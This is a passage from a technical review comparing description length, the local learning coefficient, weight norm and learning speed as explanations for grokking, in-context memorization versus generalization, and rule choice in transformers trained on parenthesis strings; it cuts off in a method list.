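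The generic value is also too high for this task. On all 2,809 pairs, the network produces 148,877 output values, and the loss depends on the weights only through these values. At a smooth solution, λ therefore can't exceed half that number, or 74,439. On the training pairs alone (about 1,124, or 40% of all pairs), the limit is 29,786. The formula gives too high a value because it counts every change to the network's function on arbitrary inputs, but only some of those changes affect the outputs when the inputs just mark the values of a and b.

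The frozen formula also doesn't quite describe the memorizing network in this experiment. Each output has 1,024 adjustable weights to fit 1,124 training pairs, which is generally too few for an exact fit. A network that reaches zero training loss must have changed its hidden layer too, and its λ can be anything up to 29,786. The formulas therefore don't settle which solution is simpler, so that has to be measured.

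### The rise and fall of the estimated LLC

Cullen and colleagues trained 100 networks on 40% of the pairs, with p = 53 and K = 1,024, varying only the seed. They estimated the LLC throughout training using only the training data. Training accuracy reached its maximum almost at once. The average LLC rose to a peak, then declined while accuracy on the unseen pairs rose sharply. The LLC kept falling after both accuracies levelled off, then plateaued. The same pattern appeared with other values of p, widths, learning rates and weight decays.

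This is the best evidence that the generalizing network has the lower learning coefficient λ, but the estimate depends on the sampler's settings. Cullen and colleagues kept these fixed across runs, with nβ = 30 and localization strength γ = 5. At these settings, a direction in which the loss is cx² contributes c/(2c + 1/6) to the estimate instead of 1/2, so it counts almost fully only if c is well above 0.08. The estimate could therefore fall because some directions became flatter, even if λ stayed the same. When Cullen and colleagues changed γ and the step size on the same network, the estimates varied by orders of magnitude. They didn't compare the estimates with their formulas directly.

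They also estimated the trace of the Hessian, the total curvature of the loss around the weights, which partly addresses the concern about flatness. The trace moved closely with the LLC until the end of grokking, so a fall in ordinary curvature might explain the fall in the LLC up to that point. Afterwards the trace rose while the LLC kept falling, so total curvature alone can't explain the later drop, although the sampler settings might still contribute to it.

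It is less clear whether a fall in complexity also explains when a network generalizes. Lakkapragada trained 500 networks at p = 53 on 40% of the pairs, and 168 of them grokked. For these he estimated the LLC before and after grokking and compared the change in free energy with the logarithm of the time between memorizing and grokking. A linear fit had a low R². He defines the change as the free energy of the memorizing network minus that of the grokked one, but then requires it to be negative, so the direction of the slope is hard to interpret. His formula comes from chemistry, where the time a reaction takes depends on the height of the energy barrier between two states, not on the difference in energy between them. He left estimating this barrier to future work.

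### Why the LLC grows with width

A network can do modular addition with 156 neurons, so the description of the rule is the same for a network of 256 neurons and one of 2,048. Cullen and colleagues found that the final LLC increased in proportion to the width, even though networks of every width generalized. They expected redundant neurons to leave the LLC unchanged, so they concluded that a wide network isn't simply a small one with redundant neurons added.

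That conclusion doesn't follow, because redundant neurons can raise λ. A linear network that computes zero needs no hidden units, yet with ten inputs and ten outputs its learning coefficient is 5 with one hidden unit and 37.5 with ten. The growth with width could therefore come from a rule of fixed size plus idle neurons that each add to λ, or from a solution that uses more distinct neurons in wider networks.

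The two possibilities predict different slopes, because an idle neuron adds at most about 26 to λ and a distinct one adds 79. The estimates lack a reliable scale, so their slope can't be compared with these numbers directly, and counting the distinct neurons in the trained networks would help more. The growth in λ also has a limit, which is 29,786 for 1,124 training pairs. A generic solution reaches it at about 377 neurons. If the estimate still rises in proportion to width far beyond that, the sampler is measuring something other than λ.

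This result makes the width test proposed earlier more promising, because λ, or at least its estimate under fixed sampling settings, changes with width in networks that all learn to add.

### Compressed networks during grokking

*The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) tracks complexity during grokking by compressing the network. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues trained small transformers on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113. The training set contained 20% of the 12,769 pairs for addition and multiplication and 30% for subtraction and division.

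Most of the information in a trained network is noise from its random initialization, so they removed as much of it as possible before compressing. They factorized and quantized the weights, and accepted the result only if the loss changed by less than a tolerance ε. They then measured its size with a standard file compressor and searched for the smallest accepted version. Factorizing a 128-by-512 matrix into two factors of rank 10 reduces the number of entries from 65,536 to 6,400.

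In networks trained with regularization, such as weight decay, the compressed size rose during memorization and fell as the network generalized. Without regularization, the networks never generalized and their compressed size stayed large. The pattern appeared at several values of ε, but it depended on how well the procedure compressed. When the raw weights were compressed, the size stayed nearly constant, and rounding alone didn't show the rise and fall for addition and subtraction in networks trained with weight decay.

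DeMoss and colleagues correctly present the compressed size as an upper bound on Kolmogorov complexity, since the compressed file and its decompressor together form a program that outputs the simplified weights. But the bound applies to the weights of one network, not the rule it computes, so the measure is a form of parameter code length, like the compressed size of the Pythia models.

Their own curves also suggest this. They plotted the compressed size of the finished networks against ε and fitted curves of the form a log ε + b. The volume law gives the same form for the number of bits needed to specify the weights, with each halving of ε adding about λ bits. The length of a description of the addition rule has no log ε term. General-purpose compressors waste some bits, so the fitted slope is at best a rough guide to λ, but it would be worth comparing with an LLC estimate for the same network.

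DeMoss and colleagues propose that the change in complexity is the central mechanism behind grokking. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) tests this directly and reports that compression follows grokking, and that forcing the weight matrices to have low rank didn't make the networks grok sooner. If that result holds, complexity falls because the network has found the rule. Both the LLC and the compressed size could then track generalization well without predicting it in advance.

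### Weight norm as a third explanation

Some researchers explain grokking using only the weight norm, which weight decay pushes down at every training step. If the memorizing solution needs larger weights than the rule, weight decay slowly moves the network from memorizing to using the rule while the training loss stays near zero. *The Geometry of Grokking* describes weight decay as mainly responsible for delayed generalization but says the exact dynamics remain unclear.

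*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) uses this idea to predict the delay before grokking. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, the weights shrink by 0.1% per step if nothing opposes the decay, so they halve in about 700 steps. The time needed to shrink from the norm of the memorizing solution to that of the generalizing solution is then proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of the two norms. The measured delays followed this linear relation for both modular addition and modular multiplication, where all 20 runs grokked. Networks did not grok on sparse parity, the task of determining whether an odd number of a few selected bits are 1. The theory predicts this outcome when the two solutions have similar norms.

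Weight norm is a different quantity from both λ and description length. In the free energy formula, it enters the constant term through the prior's penalty on large weights. In the network Cullen and colleagues study, rescaling a neuron's input weights and compensating in its output weights changes the norm but not the function or λ. DeMoss and colleagues also argue that a small norm isn't enough to make a network simple, because small weights can still store detail in their low-order digits.

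*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma et al., 2023) calls a solution more efficient if it produces larger outputs for the same weight norm. Memorizing becomes less efficient as the training set grows, because the network must store additional information for each new pair, while the efficiency of the general rule doesn't depend on the number of pairs. Weight decay should therefore favor memorizing below a critical dataset size and the rule above it.

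Varma and colleagues tested this by training networks on the full dataset until they were 100% accurate, then continuing to train them on a smaller subset for 100,000 steps. When the subset was below a certain size, the networks lost the rule and went back to memorizing. Varma and colleagues call this *ungrokking*, and it also happened on many other tasks from modular arithmetic and group theory.

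Ungrokking is hard to explain by description length alone, because the network abandons a rule that fits the smaller dataset as well as it fitted the larger one and has a much shorter description than an incomplete table of answers. Weight norm explains the change directly. The learning coefficient doesn't obviously explain it, because on a small dataset it can be equal for both solutions, at its limit of half the number of training outputs.

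The critical size is imprecise. In the ungrokking runs, networks that had already learned the rule ended with a test accuracy of about 0.7 after further training on 800 to 1,000 pairs. A network that started from random weights needed about 2,000 pairs to reach the same accuracy. Varma and colleagues call the critical size "an oversimplified concept", because initialization and training dynamics affect which solution the network finds. An experimenter should therefore look for the critical size with both kinds of network.

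Yuandong Tian's *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) gives a different reason for ungrokking. In his analysis, the amount of data determines which local optima exist. With little data they all memorize, with enough data they all generalize, and in between both kinds may coexist. An experiment on competing solutions has to use this middle range, because outside it only one kind of optimum exists.

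In Tian's networks, the learning rate also affected which solution training found. With p = 127 and the same 3,225 training pairs, the Adam optimizer found the rule at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 but a non-generalizing solution at 0.005. This is a further reason to keep the training settings the same throughout.

### Changes that would separate the accounts

At the usual training fractions, description length and LLC estimates both favor the rule over memorization, so grokking is evidence for some kind of simplicity bias but not for one measure over the other. The standard test, which varies the amount of data and compares the odds, is also hard to apply because there are only p² pairs, and each pair added to the training set changes the memorizing solution, increasing both its λ and its description length.

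The training fraction can still separate the two accounts, because the training set size at which the rule becomes simpler than memorizing is different under each. Storing one pair with its answer takes at most 3 · 5.7 = 17 bits, so if the addition program takes 100 bits, it is shorter than the table after about six pairs. For the learning coefficient, an exact fit fixes 53 outputs per pair, which adds at most 26.5 to λ. The rule with 156 neurons has λ = 12,324, so it becomes simpler only after 465 pairs, or 17% of the total. Between those sizes, description length favors the rule, while λ does not clearly favor either solution. If idle neurons add to λ, the 465-pair threshold rises, possibly to more than 1,300.

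These thresholds depend on assumptions that an experimenter would have to check. The overhead of running a program on a neural network could multiply the description length many times, as in Bushnaq's bound, and move the first threshold into the hundreds. A safer test uses the way each threshold changes with p, where a constant overhead cancels:

| Change | Description length | Learning coefficient |
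|---|---|---|
| p from 53 to 107 | critical size falls by about 15% | critical size doubles, from 465 to 951 pairs |
| p from 53 to 211 | critical size falls by about 25% | critical size quadruples, to 1,887 pairs |
| wider network, same p and data | no change | critical size rises if extra neurons add to λ |

The predictions for p come from the 156-neuron construction, which uses 3(p − 1) neurons in general. Real networks may use fewer frequencies and have a small remaining loss. If so, the experimenter should count the distinct neurons at each p and recalculate the predictions. The experimenter should also measure the weight norms of both solutions, because the norm account has its own critical size, which may also grow with p.

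For the width test, the experimenter needs a training set on which some seeds generalize and others don't. Lakkapragada's setting, where 34% of the runs grokked, could be a starting point, although some of the others might have grokked with more training. With 500 seeds per width, the standard error of that share is about 2 percentage points, so a change of 6 points between two widths would be detectable. With 100 seeds per width, the change would have to be about 13 points.

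Width also affects how fast a network memorizes and how fast it finds the rule. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) investigates whether these speeds can predict the model size at which grokking begins. If they can, a change in the share of seeds that generalize might have nothing to do with λ. Training the networks at each width until the share stops changing, and starting half of them from the rule, would reduce this problem. If the networks that start from the rule keep it at one width and lose it at another, with the same data and weight decay, description length can't be the cause. The experimenter would still have to distinguish λ from weight norm, for instance by repeating the comparison with several strengths of weight decay.

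## Memorizing against generalizing in in-context learning

In modular addition, adding training pairs also changes what a memorizing network has to store. *In-context learning* avoids this problem. A transformer learns in context when it works out a task from the examples in its prompt, without changing its weights. Researchers can generate any number of training sequences from a fixed set of D tasks, where D is the *task diversity*, so the amount of data can grow while the content to memorize stays the same.

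Suppose each task is an urn of red and blue balls, and training uses two urns, one with 90% red balls and one with 20%. Each sequence is a series of draws from one urn, and the network predicts the next ball. It can memorize the two urns and use the draws to infer which one they came from, or it can estimate the share of red balls from the counts alone, which works for any urn. After three red balls in a row, memorizing gives an 89% chance of red and counting gives 80%, so memorizing is more accurate if the balls came from the first urn. On a new urn that gives 50 red balls in 100 draws, memorizing gives a 20% chance of red, because the draws fit the second urn better than the first, while counting gives 50%.

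Memorizing therefore has the lower training loss, while counting seems simpler, at least when there are many urns. If simplicity matters, a network should count at first and switch to memorizing at some critical sample size. Networks that grok modular addition switch in the opposite direction, from memorizing to generalizing.

### A Bayesian formula with a description-length penalty

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, tested this idea in three settings:

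- Balls and urns. Each urn has 8, 12 or 16 types of ball in random proportions, and the network predicts the next ball.
- Linear regression. Each task is a hidden list of coefficients. The prompt contains inputs and the noisy outputs that these coefficients produce, and the network predicts the next output.
- Classification. The training set contains D random items, each with one of two labels. The prompt shows noisy copies of some items with their labels, then another noisy copy of one of them. The network can recall the item's label or copy it from the prompt.

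They defined two ideal Bayesian predictors for each setting. The memorizing predictor starts with equal probability on each of the D training tasks, and the generalizing predictor starts with the distribution those tasks came from. In linear regression, the generalizing predictor is *ridge regression*, a least-squares fit with a penalty on large coefficients.

Wurgaft and colleagues trained small transformers for 100,000 steps at eleven values of D, the number of training tasks, from 4 to 4,096. They placed each network's predictions on a scale from 0 (generalizing) to 1 (memorizing). The networks memorized when there were few tasks and generalized when there were many. At intermediate values of D, the networks first came close to generalizing, then moved towards memorizing, which researchers call *transient generalization*. Wurgaft and colleagues drew 72 maps of this behavior over D and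 training time, each for a different combination of setting, prompt length, task size and width.

Their formula for the log odds of memorizing over generalizing after n training steps is

g · n^(1−a) · ΔL − ln 2 · (K_M^b − K_G^b).

Here ΔL is the loss gap between the two ideal predictors on the training tasks, K_M and K_G are the description lengths of the memorizing and generalizing predictors, and a, b and g are fitted numbers (α, β and γ in the paper). The exponent a makes evidence accumulate more slowly, because a network learns less from each example than an ideal Bayesian would. The exponent b converts description length into a measure of how hard the predictor is to implement in a transformer. The formula predicts the network's output as an average of the two predictors, weighted by these odds.

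To estimate K, they compressed the Python code of each predictor, together with any data it needs, using four standard compressors and took the smallest result. The memorizing predictor needs a table of all D tasks, so its K grows with D, while K_G stays the same. They computed this estimate from the rule, not from a network's weights, so it measures description length in the sense used so far. The estimate leaves out PyTorch, the software library that both predictors call.

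The table contains real numbers, however, so its length depends on their precision. At 32 bits per probability, 64 urns with eight probabilities each take 16,384 bits. After 100,000 steps with 64 sequences of 128 balls each, a network has seen about 12.8 million balls from each urn. By the ½ log n rule, that much data determines each probability to only about 12 bits. A table that stored the probabilities only as precisely as the data allow would grow with log n, as the learning-coefficient penalty does, so the table's fixed length comes partly from the choice of number format.

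### How well the formula fits

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the three numbers on 80% of the combinations of D and training time and held out the other 20%. Across the maps, the formula closely matched the networks' outputs, with an average R² of 0.97 for linear regression, rank correlation of 0.97 for the urns, and agreement score of 0.92 for classification. The predicted odds, expressed as probabilities, also had correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 with the measured positions between the two predictors, although the fit didn't use those positions.

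These are strong results for three fitted numbers, but they are a weaker test of the complexity term than they appear. The held-out combinations came from the same grid as the fitted ones, with the same architecture and setting. Much of each map also lies far from the boundary between memorizing and generalizing, and there any penalty of about the right size gives the same answer. The formula doesn't cover the start of training, when networks resemble neither predictor.

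Setting the log odds to zero gives the time of the switch:

n* = [ln 2 · (K_M^b − K_G^b) / (g · ΔL)]^(1/(1−a)).

If a is 0.5, for instance, doubling the ratio in brackets quadruples n*. As D grows, the numerator rises and the loss gap shrinks, so the formula predicts that the switch time grows faster than D. Wurgaft and colleagues tested this with urns by training for 2 million steps at D = 256 and 10 million at D = 512, while gradually lowering the learning rate. The switch time did grow faster than D, but at the two largest values of D the networks moved towards memorizing more slowly than predicted.

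The exponent b matters most for the description-length account. Suppose each predictor's code compresses to 4,000 bits, and the memorizing predictor's table adds 16,384. The standard prior 2^(−K) then favors generalizing by 16,384 bits. With b = 0.5, the advantage is only √20,384 − √4,000 ≈ 80 bits. When Wurgaft and colleagues removed b, the formula penalized complexity far too heavily, and when they removed a, it predicted the switch to memorizing much too early. Their data therefore support a penalty that increases with description length, but not the prior 2^(−K).

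The formula also failed at low task diversity in three classification maps. The networks memorized there even though the two predictors had similar losses and their code compressed to about the same size. The formula probably failed because copying a label from the prompt is harder for a transformer than the short code for it would imply. Wurgaft and colleagues corrected this by multiplying the code length of the generalizing predictor by five in those maps only. This factor works like a fourth fitted number, and the need for it shows that code length in a given description language can be a poor measure of how simple a predictor is for a network.

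### Why wider networks memorize more

Networks with a wider hidden layer memorized more. The formula matched this only because the fitted b fell roughly exponentially as the width increased. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that larger models penalize complexity less. This describes the effect but doesn't explain it, because neither predictor's description changes with width. With b fixed, the formula can predict a shift only if a or g changes.

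The learning coefficient λ depends on the architecture, so it could explain why a wider layer favors memorizing. The difference in λ between the memorizing and generalizing solutions would have to shrink with width. An overall rise in λ, like the one in the modular addition networks, wouldn't be enough. A wider layer may also store the tasks more accurately, which increases the memorizing solution's advantage in loss, or it may memorize faster.

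### The learning coefficient in the same kind of switch

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) used the LLC to study the same switch in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights on linear regression with eight coefficients and 16 examples per prompt. The number of tasks ranged from 1 to 32,768, except for one network that received a new task in every sequence. Each larger set of tasks contained the smaller ones, and all networks started from the same initial weights.

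Networks trained on up to 128 tasks ended close to the memorizing predictor, and those trained on 362 or more ended close to ridge regression. With 16 to 128 tasks, the loss on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose. It reached its minimum later with more tasks, at step 2,570 with 16 tasks, 9,200 with 64 and 14,700 with 128.

Carroll and colleagues explain this with the free energy formula. With few tasks, they expect the memorizing solution to have both a lower loss and a lower λ than ridge regression, so training goes straight to it. With an intermediate number, it has a lower loss but a higher λ, so the network should first approach ridge regression and then move to the memorizing solution. With many tasks, the loss gap is so small and the difference in λ so large that the switch would come only after an enormous amount of data.

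Their LLC estimates support most of this. The estimate for the fully trained memorizing networks rose with the number of tasks and passed the estimate for ridge regression at about the number of tasks where transient generalization began. So memorizing had the lower LLC when there were few tasks. This is the same bias toward memorizing that the compressed code missed in the three classification maps, although the two groups used different settings and networks.

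The sampler settings also give some reason to trust these estimates more than those for the Pythia models. With nβ = 30 and a localization strength of 0.01, a direction in which the loss is cx² contributes almost the full 1/2 to the estimate unless c is below about 0.001. But the estimate for memorizing networks stopped rising above 32 tasks. Carroll and colleagues did not expect this, and suggest that the networks only approximated the memorizing predictor.

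LLC estimates made during training partly supported the explanation. For some numbers of tasks, the LLC rose sharply at about the time the network began to move away from ridge regression, as the explanation requires. For larger numbers of tasks, the network switched later, and the LLC rose less or not at all. By then the LLC of every network was falling, possibly because many weights were collapsing towards zero, and this fall could have hidden a rise.

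### The same direction but no agreed timing

Both accounts predict that a network generalizes first and memorizes later, and that the switch comes later when there are more tasks. Carroll and colleagues did not predict when the switch occurs. Neither account gives the right time if n is the number of training sequences.

In a rough calculation for 64 tasks, both the learning coefficient and description length predict that the network switches from ridge regression to memorizing much earlier than it did. Ridge regression has to infer eight coefficients from each prompt, which adds about 18 nats of log loss per sequence compared with a predictor that knows the task. The memorizing predictor only has to identify one of 64 tasks, which adds at most ln 64 ≈ 4.2 nats. The loss gap is therefore about 14 nats, assuming both predictors are well calibrated. Even with the largest possible difference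 in λ, which is half the number of weights, or about 1.3 million, n*/ln n* = Δλ/ΔL puts the switch after about 1.35 million sequences, or 1,300 steps. The network began to leave ridge regression only at step 9,200. Description length predicts a switch after about 800 sequences, less than one training batch, because a table of 64 tasks at 32 bits per coefficient takes only 16,384 bits.

Wurgaft and colleagues deal with this through the fitted numbers a and g, which convert training steps into a much smaller effective amount of data. The free energy formula needs a similar conversion before it can predict a time. Without one, only the relative change in timing can be compared:

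| From 32 to 128 tasks | Change |
|---|---|
| Table of memorized tasks | about 4 times longer |
| Estimated LLC of the memorizing solution | about the same |
| Loss gap, by the calculation above | about 10% smaller |
| Predicted n*, description length with b = 1 and a = 0 | about 4.4 times later |
| Predicted n*, learning coefficient | about 1.1 times later |
| Observed step where the loss on new tasks was lowest | 4.6 times later (3,180 to 14,700) |

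At face value, this favors description length, but the evidence is weak. The learning rate rose steadily over the first 50,000 steps, so a step at 14,700 changed the weights much more than a step at 3,180. The lowest loss on new tasks marks the start of the switch, not the point where both solutions are equally probable. There was only one run for each number of tasks. If the LLC plateau comes from networks that memorized imperfectly, the true λ of the memorizing solution may keep rising with the number of tasks, as the learning-coefficient explanation requires.

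The two studies also disagree about what happens with many tasks. Carroll and colleagues found a threshold number of tasks above which their networks never left ridge regression, although the free energy formula implies that they eventually should. They considered limited capacity, too little training, a loss of the ability to change late in training, and a real difference between Bayesian learning and gradient descent, but couldn't decide between these explanations. Wurgaft and colleagues found that, above the threshold, their networks still moved slowly towards the memorizing end of the scale. In the formula, the time to the switch can approach infinity as the loss gap approaches zero, so a very late switch would look like a threshold in any run of practical length. However, Wurgaft and colleagues' scale measures relative distance, so a network can move towards the memorizing end while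 still getting closer to both predictors.

### Learning speed as a rival explanation

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, explain whether a network memorizes or generalizes without assuming a preference for simple solutions. In their classification task, the prompt always contains an exact copy of the target item with its label. Their network has one attention layer, which can find the copy and read off its label, followed by a small ordinary network that can memorize labels.

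In their theory, the memorizing and copying parts of the network learn separately and their outputs are added. Copying starts very slowly, at a speed proportional to the error that memorizing has not yet corrected. If the network memorizes all D labels first, no error remains and copying never develops. If copying develops first, the network generalizes. A larger D favors copying because memorizing takes longer, not because the network runs out of capacity. They tested the memorizing part alone on 500 to 50,000 items, and it had enough capacity for all of them. The time it needed grew as about D^0.7.

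The time needed to learn copying is proportional to the prompt length C. The threshold task diversity should therefore grow as C^(1/0.7) = C^1.43, so doubling the prompt length should raise it about 2.7-fold. In the trained transformers, the exponent was 1.41. This is a good test because Nguyen and Reddy measured the 0.7 in separate experiments rather than fitting it to the threshold.

The theory also predicts that the time to learn copying depends exponentially on the initial strength of the attention. Raising that strength by one should lower the threshold to about a quarter of its value, although it changes neither complexity measure. Near the threshold, random differences in initialization should also determine whether a network learns to copy. In about 250 runs near the threshold, networks either learned to copy fairly early or never did, with few exceptions.

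Another experiment is harder to explain by complexity. Nguyen and Reddy gave every prompt equal numbers of the two labels. In ordinary prompts the numbers differ by chance, and this slight imbalance pushes the attention layer towards copying. With balanced prompts, far fewer networks learned to copy and the threshold was much higher. The programs for copying and memorizing are the same in both cases, so description length can't explain the change. The learning coefficient depends on the data distribution and might change, but nobody has shown that it does.

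The theory explains transient generalization differently. Once the network can copy, little error remains, so memorizing slows down sharply. If the copying signal has strength 5, memorizing slows by a factor of e⁵, or about 150. The network then loses the ability to copy only if regularization acts more strongly on the attention layer than on the memorizing part. This fits the task the theory studies, where copying and memorizing can both bring the loss close to zero, so neither complexity account predicts a late switch. It doesn't fit the networks of Carroll and colleagues, which moved away from ridge regression even though training used no explicit regularization. In those networks, the memorizing solution had a lower loss, which favors a switch.

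*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) supports both the importance of speed and the Bayesian view. It reports one change to training that speeds up memorizing when there are few tasks without affecting generalizing when there are many, and another that delays generalizing without affecting memorizing. It also estimates by extrapolation that with more than about 7,000 tasks a network would never leave the generalizing solution, but this threshold is a hypothesis.

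*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) gives a theory of how a transformer learns documents generated from D topics. The transformer first learns in context, then specializes in the topics it has seen. The in-context stage lasts longer when there are more topics. The theory's predictions match trained transformers without fitted parameters. The number of words needed to specialize grows in proportion to D times the vocabulary size, which is roughly the number of probabilities needed to describe all the topics. A regular model that stores the topics directly would have a learning coefficient of half that number. The result therefore fits the learning-coefficient account, but it doesn't rule out description length, because the description length of a table of the topics grows in the same proportion at fixed precision.

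### The comparison that would decide

The networks of Wurgaft and colleagues would allow a direct test of the two complexity terms. An experimenter would estimate the LLC of the memorizing and generalizing solutions in those networks and replace the description-length term with

Δλ · ln(g · n^(1−a)),

where Δλ is the LLC of the memorizing solution minus that of the generalizing one, and g · n^(1−a) is the effective amount of data. The rest of the formula stays the same. This version has two fitted numbers, a and g, where the original has three, because the experimenter measures Δλ and does not fit it.

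The substitution follows naturally from the derivation by Wurgaft and colleagues, which starts with the total prior probability of all the weights that compute a given predictor and assumes that it equals 2^(−K^b). Singular learning theory estimates this probability from the volume of weights that approximate the predictor closely enough for the data, which gives the λ log n penalty.

Fitting both versions to one map would probably not separate them. With batches of 64 sequences, the logarithm of the number of sequences rises by only about 40% between 1,000 and 100,000 steps, and small changes in a and g could hide that difference. A better test would be to fit both versions on hidden layers of 32 and 256 units, then predict the boundary at 512 units without refitting. With b fixed, the description-length term is the same at every width, while the learning-coefficient term changes with the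 LLC measured at 512 units. If the learning-coefficient version's boundary moves by the right amount, it has predicted a shift that the original formula needed a new value of b to match.

Measuring the two LLCs is the main difficulty:

- The memorizing solution is easy to obtain with few tasks, but networks trained on many tasks never reach it. The experimenter could train a network to imitate the ideal memorizing predictor, although its LLC might differ from that of a network that found the solution by ordinary training.
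- The generalizing solution may not be a local minimum of the loss on D tasks, since a small step towards memorizing can reduce the loss. A sampler started there could drift away and give a negative estimate. Carroll and colleagues used the network trained on unlimited tasks as a substitute for every D.
- The estimates depend on the sampler's settings. If the formula needs an extra factor to correct their scale, it has three fitted numbers too, and only its accuracy at the held-out width can favor it.

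The test also needs a check for learning speed, because a wider layer may memorize faster. If changing the initial strength of the attention moves the boundary a long way while both complexity measures stay the same, speed explains at least part of the result. Running several seeds per setting would show how much of the remaining variation is due to chance.

A search of preprints since June 2025 found no study that made this comparison, though it did not cover blogs or forums. Wurgaft and colleagues did not attempt it, because the LLC is a property of a network, not of an ideal predictor. They assumed a simple link between a predictor's description length and how hard it is to implement, and suggested replacing that link with measures that depend on the architecture, naming the LLC as one candidate. Their urn networks would be a practical place to start, since they have a single layer and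 each map needs only eleven training runs.

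## Two rules that fit the same training data

In the in-context learning experiments, memorizing had the lower training loss, so the result depended on accuracy as well as complexity. Complexity matters more directly when both solutions are right on every training example. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) trained small transformers to label strings of parentheses true or false, using training data that fit two rules. *Equal-Count* accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing parentheses. *Nested* also requires every closing parenthesis to match an earlier opening one, as in `(())()`.

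The *height* at any point in a sequence is the number of opening parentheses minus the number of closing ones so far. Equal-Count requires a final height of zero. Nested also requires that the height never fall below zero.

### How the excluded strings reveal the rule

Every nested string has equal counts, so the rules disagree only on strings that have equal counts but are not nested, such as `())(`, whose height falls to −1 at the third character. Of the 184,756 strings with ten parentheses of each kind, 167,960 are not nested. Li and colleagues left all such strings out of training, so every training string labeled true satisfied both rules and every one labeled false satisfied neither.

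After training, they tested each network on 1,000 excluded strings. A network that rejects all of them follows Nested, and one that accepts all of them follows Equal-Count. Every network had at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the kind used in training, so ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal which rule a network learned.

A score between these extremes can indicate a third rule. Eighteen networks accepted an excluded string if its first character was an opening parenthesis. At length 20, 92,378 of the excluded strings (55%) begin with a closing parenthesis, which matches the share these networks rejected. The first-character rule would fail on about half the false training strings, so the networks must have used something else there. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training, because all 18 networks had one layer and no weight decay.

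### How often each rule appeared

Li and colleagues trained 270 networks with one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and three strengths of weight decay. Each combination had 15 runs, from five initializations and three data orders.

| Layers | Rejected no excluded strings | Rejected at least 90% | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2 | 0 | 15 | 75 |
| 3 | 5 | 13 | 72 |

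Only three networks followed Nested perfectly. Most of the deeper networks fell between the two extremes, so the share counted as having learned Nested depends on the cutoff. Two-layer networks leaned towards Nested, and only 2% of them rejected fewer than a fifth of the excluded strings. Three-layer networks varied most.

Several other choices changed the balance:

- Weight decay favored Equal-Count in networks with one or three layers but Nested in networks with two.
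- The number of attention heads made no significant difference. It didn't change the number of weights.
- Initialization and data order mattered about equally. In the most extreme cases, changing one of them moved the score by more than 90 percentage points.
- Architecture mattered too. All the LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a string one character at a time, rejected more than 60% of the excluded strings.

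Networks generally settled on Nested later than on Equal-Count, often long after they had fitted the training data. A short training run could therefore make Equal-Count look more favored than it is.

Li and colleagues used depth, weight decay and number of heads to predict which networks would follow Nested. Their predictor ranked a Nested network above a non-Nested one 95% of the time. On held-out combinations of depth and weight decay, this fell to 54%, barely better than guessing. Predictions from attention patterns on ordinary strings still reached 73% to 75%. To count as predicting the learned rule, a complexity measure such as the LLC should do at least that well on held-out settings.

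### Which rule has the shorter program

A program can check both rules by tracking the height. Take a language of four-bit symbols, as in the cheese example. "Each" starts a loop over the characters, "up" and "down" change the height, and "end" closes the loop. The programs are:

- Equal-Count: each if open up else down end accept if height = 0
- Nested: each if open up else down if height < 0 reject end accept if height = 0

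Equal-Count takes 12 symbols, or 48 bits, and Nested takes 17, or 68 bits. The prior 2^(−K) then favors Equal-Count by about a million to one.

A language that edits strings reverses the order. Repeatedly deleting `()` empties a string exactly when it is nested. If the program also deletes `)(`, it empties every string with equal counts. With "repeat" meaning "until nothing changes", the programs are:

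- Nested: repeat delete accept if empty
- Equal-Count: repeat delete delete ) ( accept if empty

Nested now takes 7 symbols and Equal-Count takes 10. At four bits per symbol, Nested is 12 bits shorter, which gives odds of 4,096 to 1 in its favor.

Nested also has the shorter formula. Two strings of the same length with equal counts can't differ in exactly one character, so a DNF formula needs a separate clause for every accepted string, and each clause has to include every character.

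| Language | Equal-Count | Nested | Shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting program | 48 bits | 68 bits | Equal-Count |
| String-editing program | 40 bits | 28 bits | Nested |
| DNF formula, length 20 | 184,756 clauses | 16,796 clauses | Nested |

Choosing the language that most resembles the network gives the wrong prediction here. The counting program resembles an LSTM, because both read the string from left to right and update a memory, but it favors Equal-Count, which none of the LSTMs learned.

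Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) compared grammars instead of programs in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*. Their training sentences fit both a rule that a verb agrees with its grammatical subject and a rule that it agrees with the nearest noun before it. For "my zebra by the yaks", the subject rule gives "swims" and the nearest-noun rule gives "swim". They calculated a posterior, which combines a grammar's simplicity with its fit to the data, for hierarchical grammars, which build sentences from phrases, and for regular grammars, which build them word by word. Transformers tended to learn the hierarchical rule when the hierarchical grammar had the higher posterior, and failed to learn it in a case where the regular grammar had the higher posterior.

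This is some of the best evidence that a form of description length, measured in a language chosen without looking at the weights, predicts what networks learn. However, the evidence is a correlation, and the posterior depends on fit as well as simplicity. Ahuja and colleagues also found that only language modeling, which trains a network to predict every word of a text, consistently led to the hierarchical rule across their tasks. Networks trained on classification often did not learn that rule. The parentheses task is a classification task, so comparing grammars may not predict which rule a network learns from it.

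### Choosing the rule by changing the training data

In *Patterning*, George Wang and Daniel Murfet used the parentheses task to test whether changing the learning coefficients of the two solutions changes which one networks learn. They did this by adding strings that both rules label correctly. Their method has six steps:

1. Choose networks that represent each rule. From 30 of Li and colleagues' networks, with two or three layers, they took the three that rejected the most excluded strings (about 91%) and the three that rejected the fewest (11%, 0.1% and none).
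2. Sample weights near each network, as in LLC estimation, and record the loss on each of 1,024 training strings.
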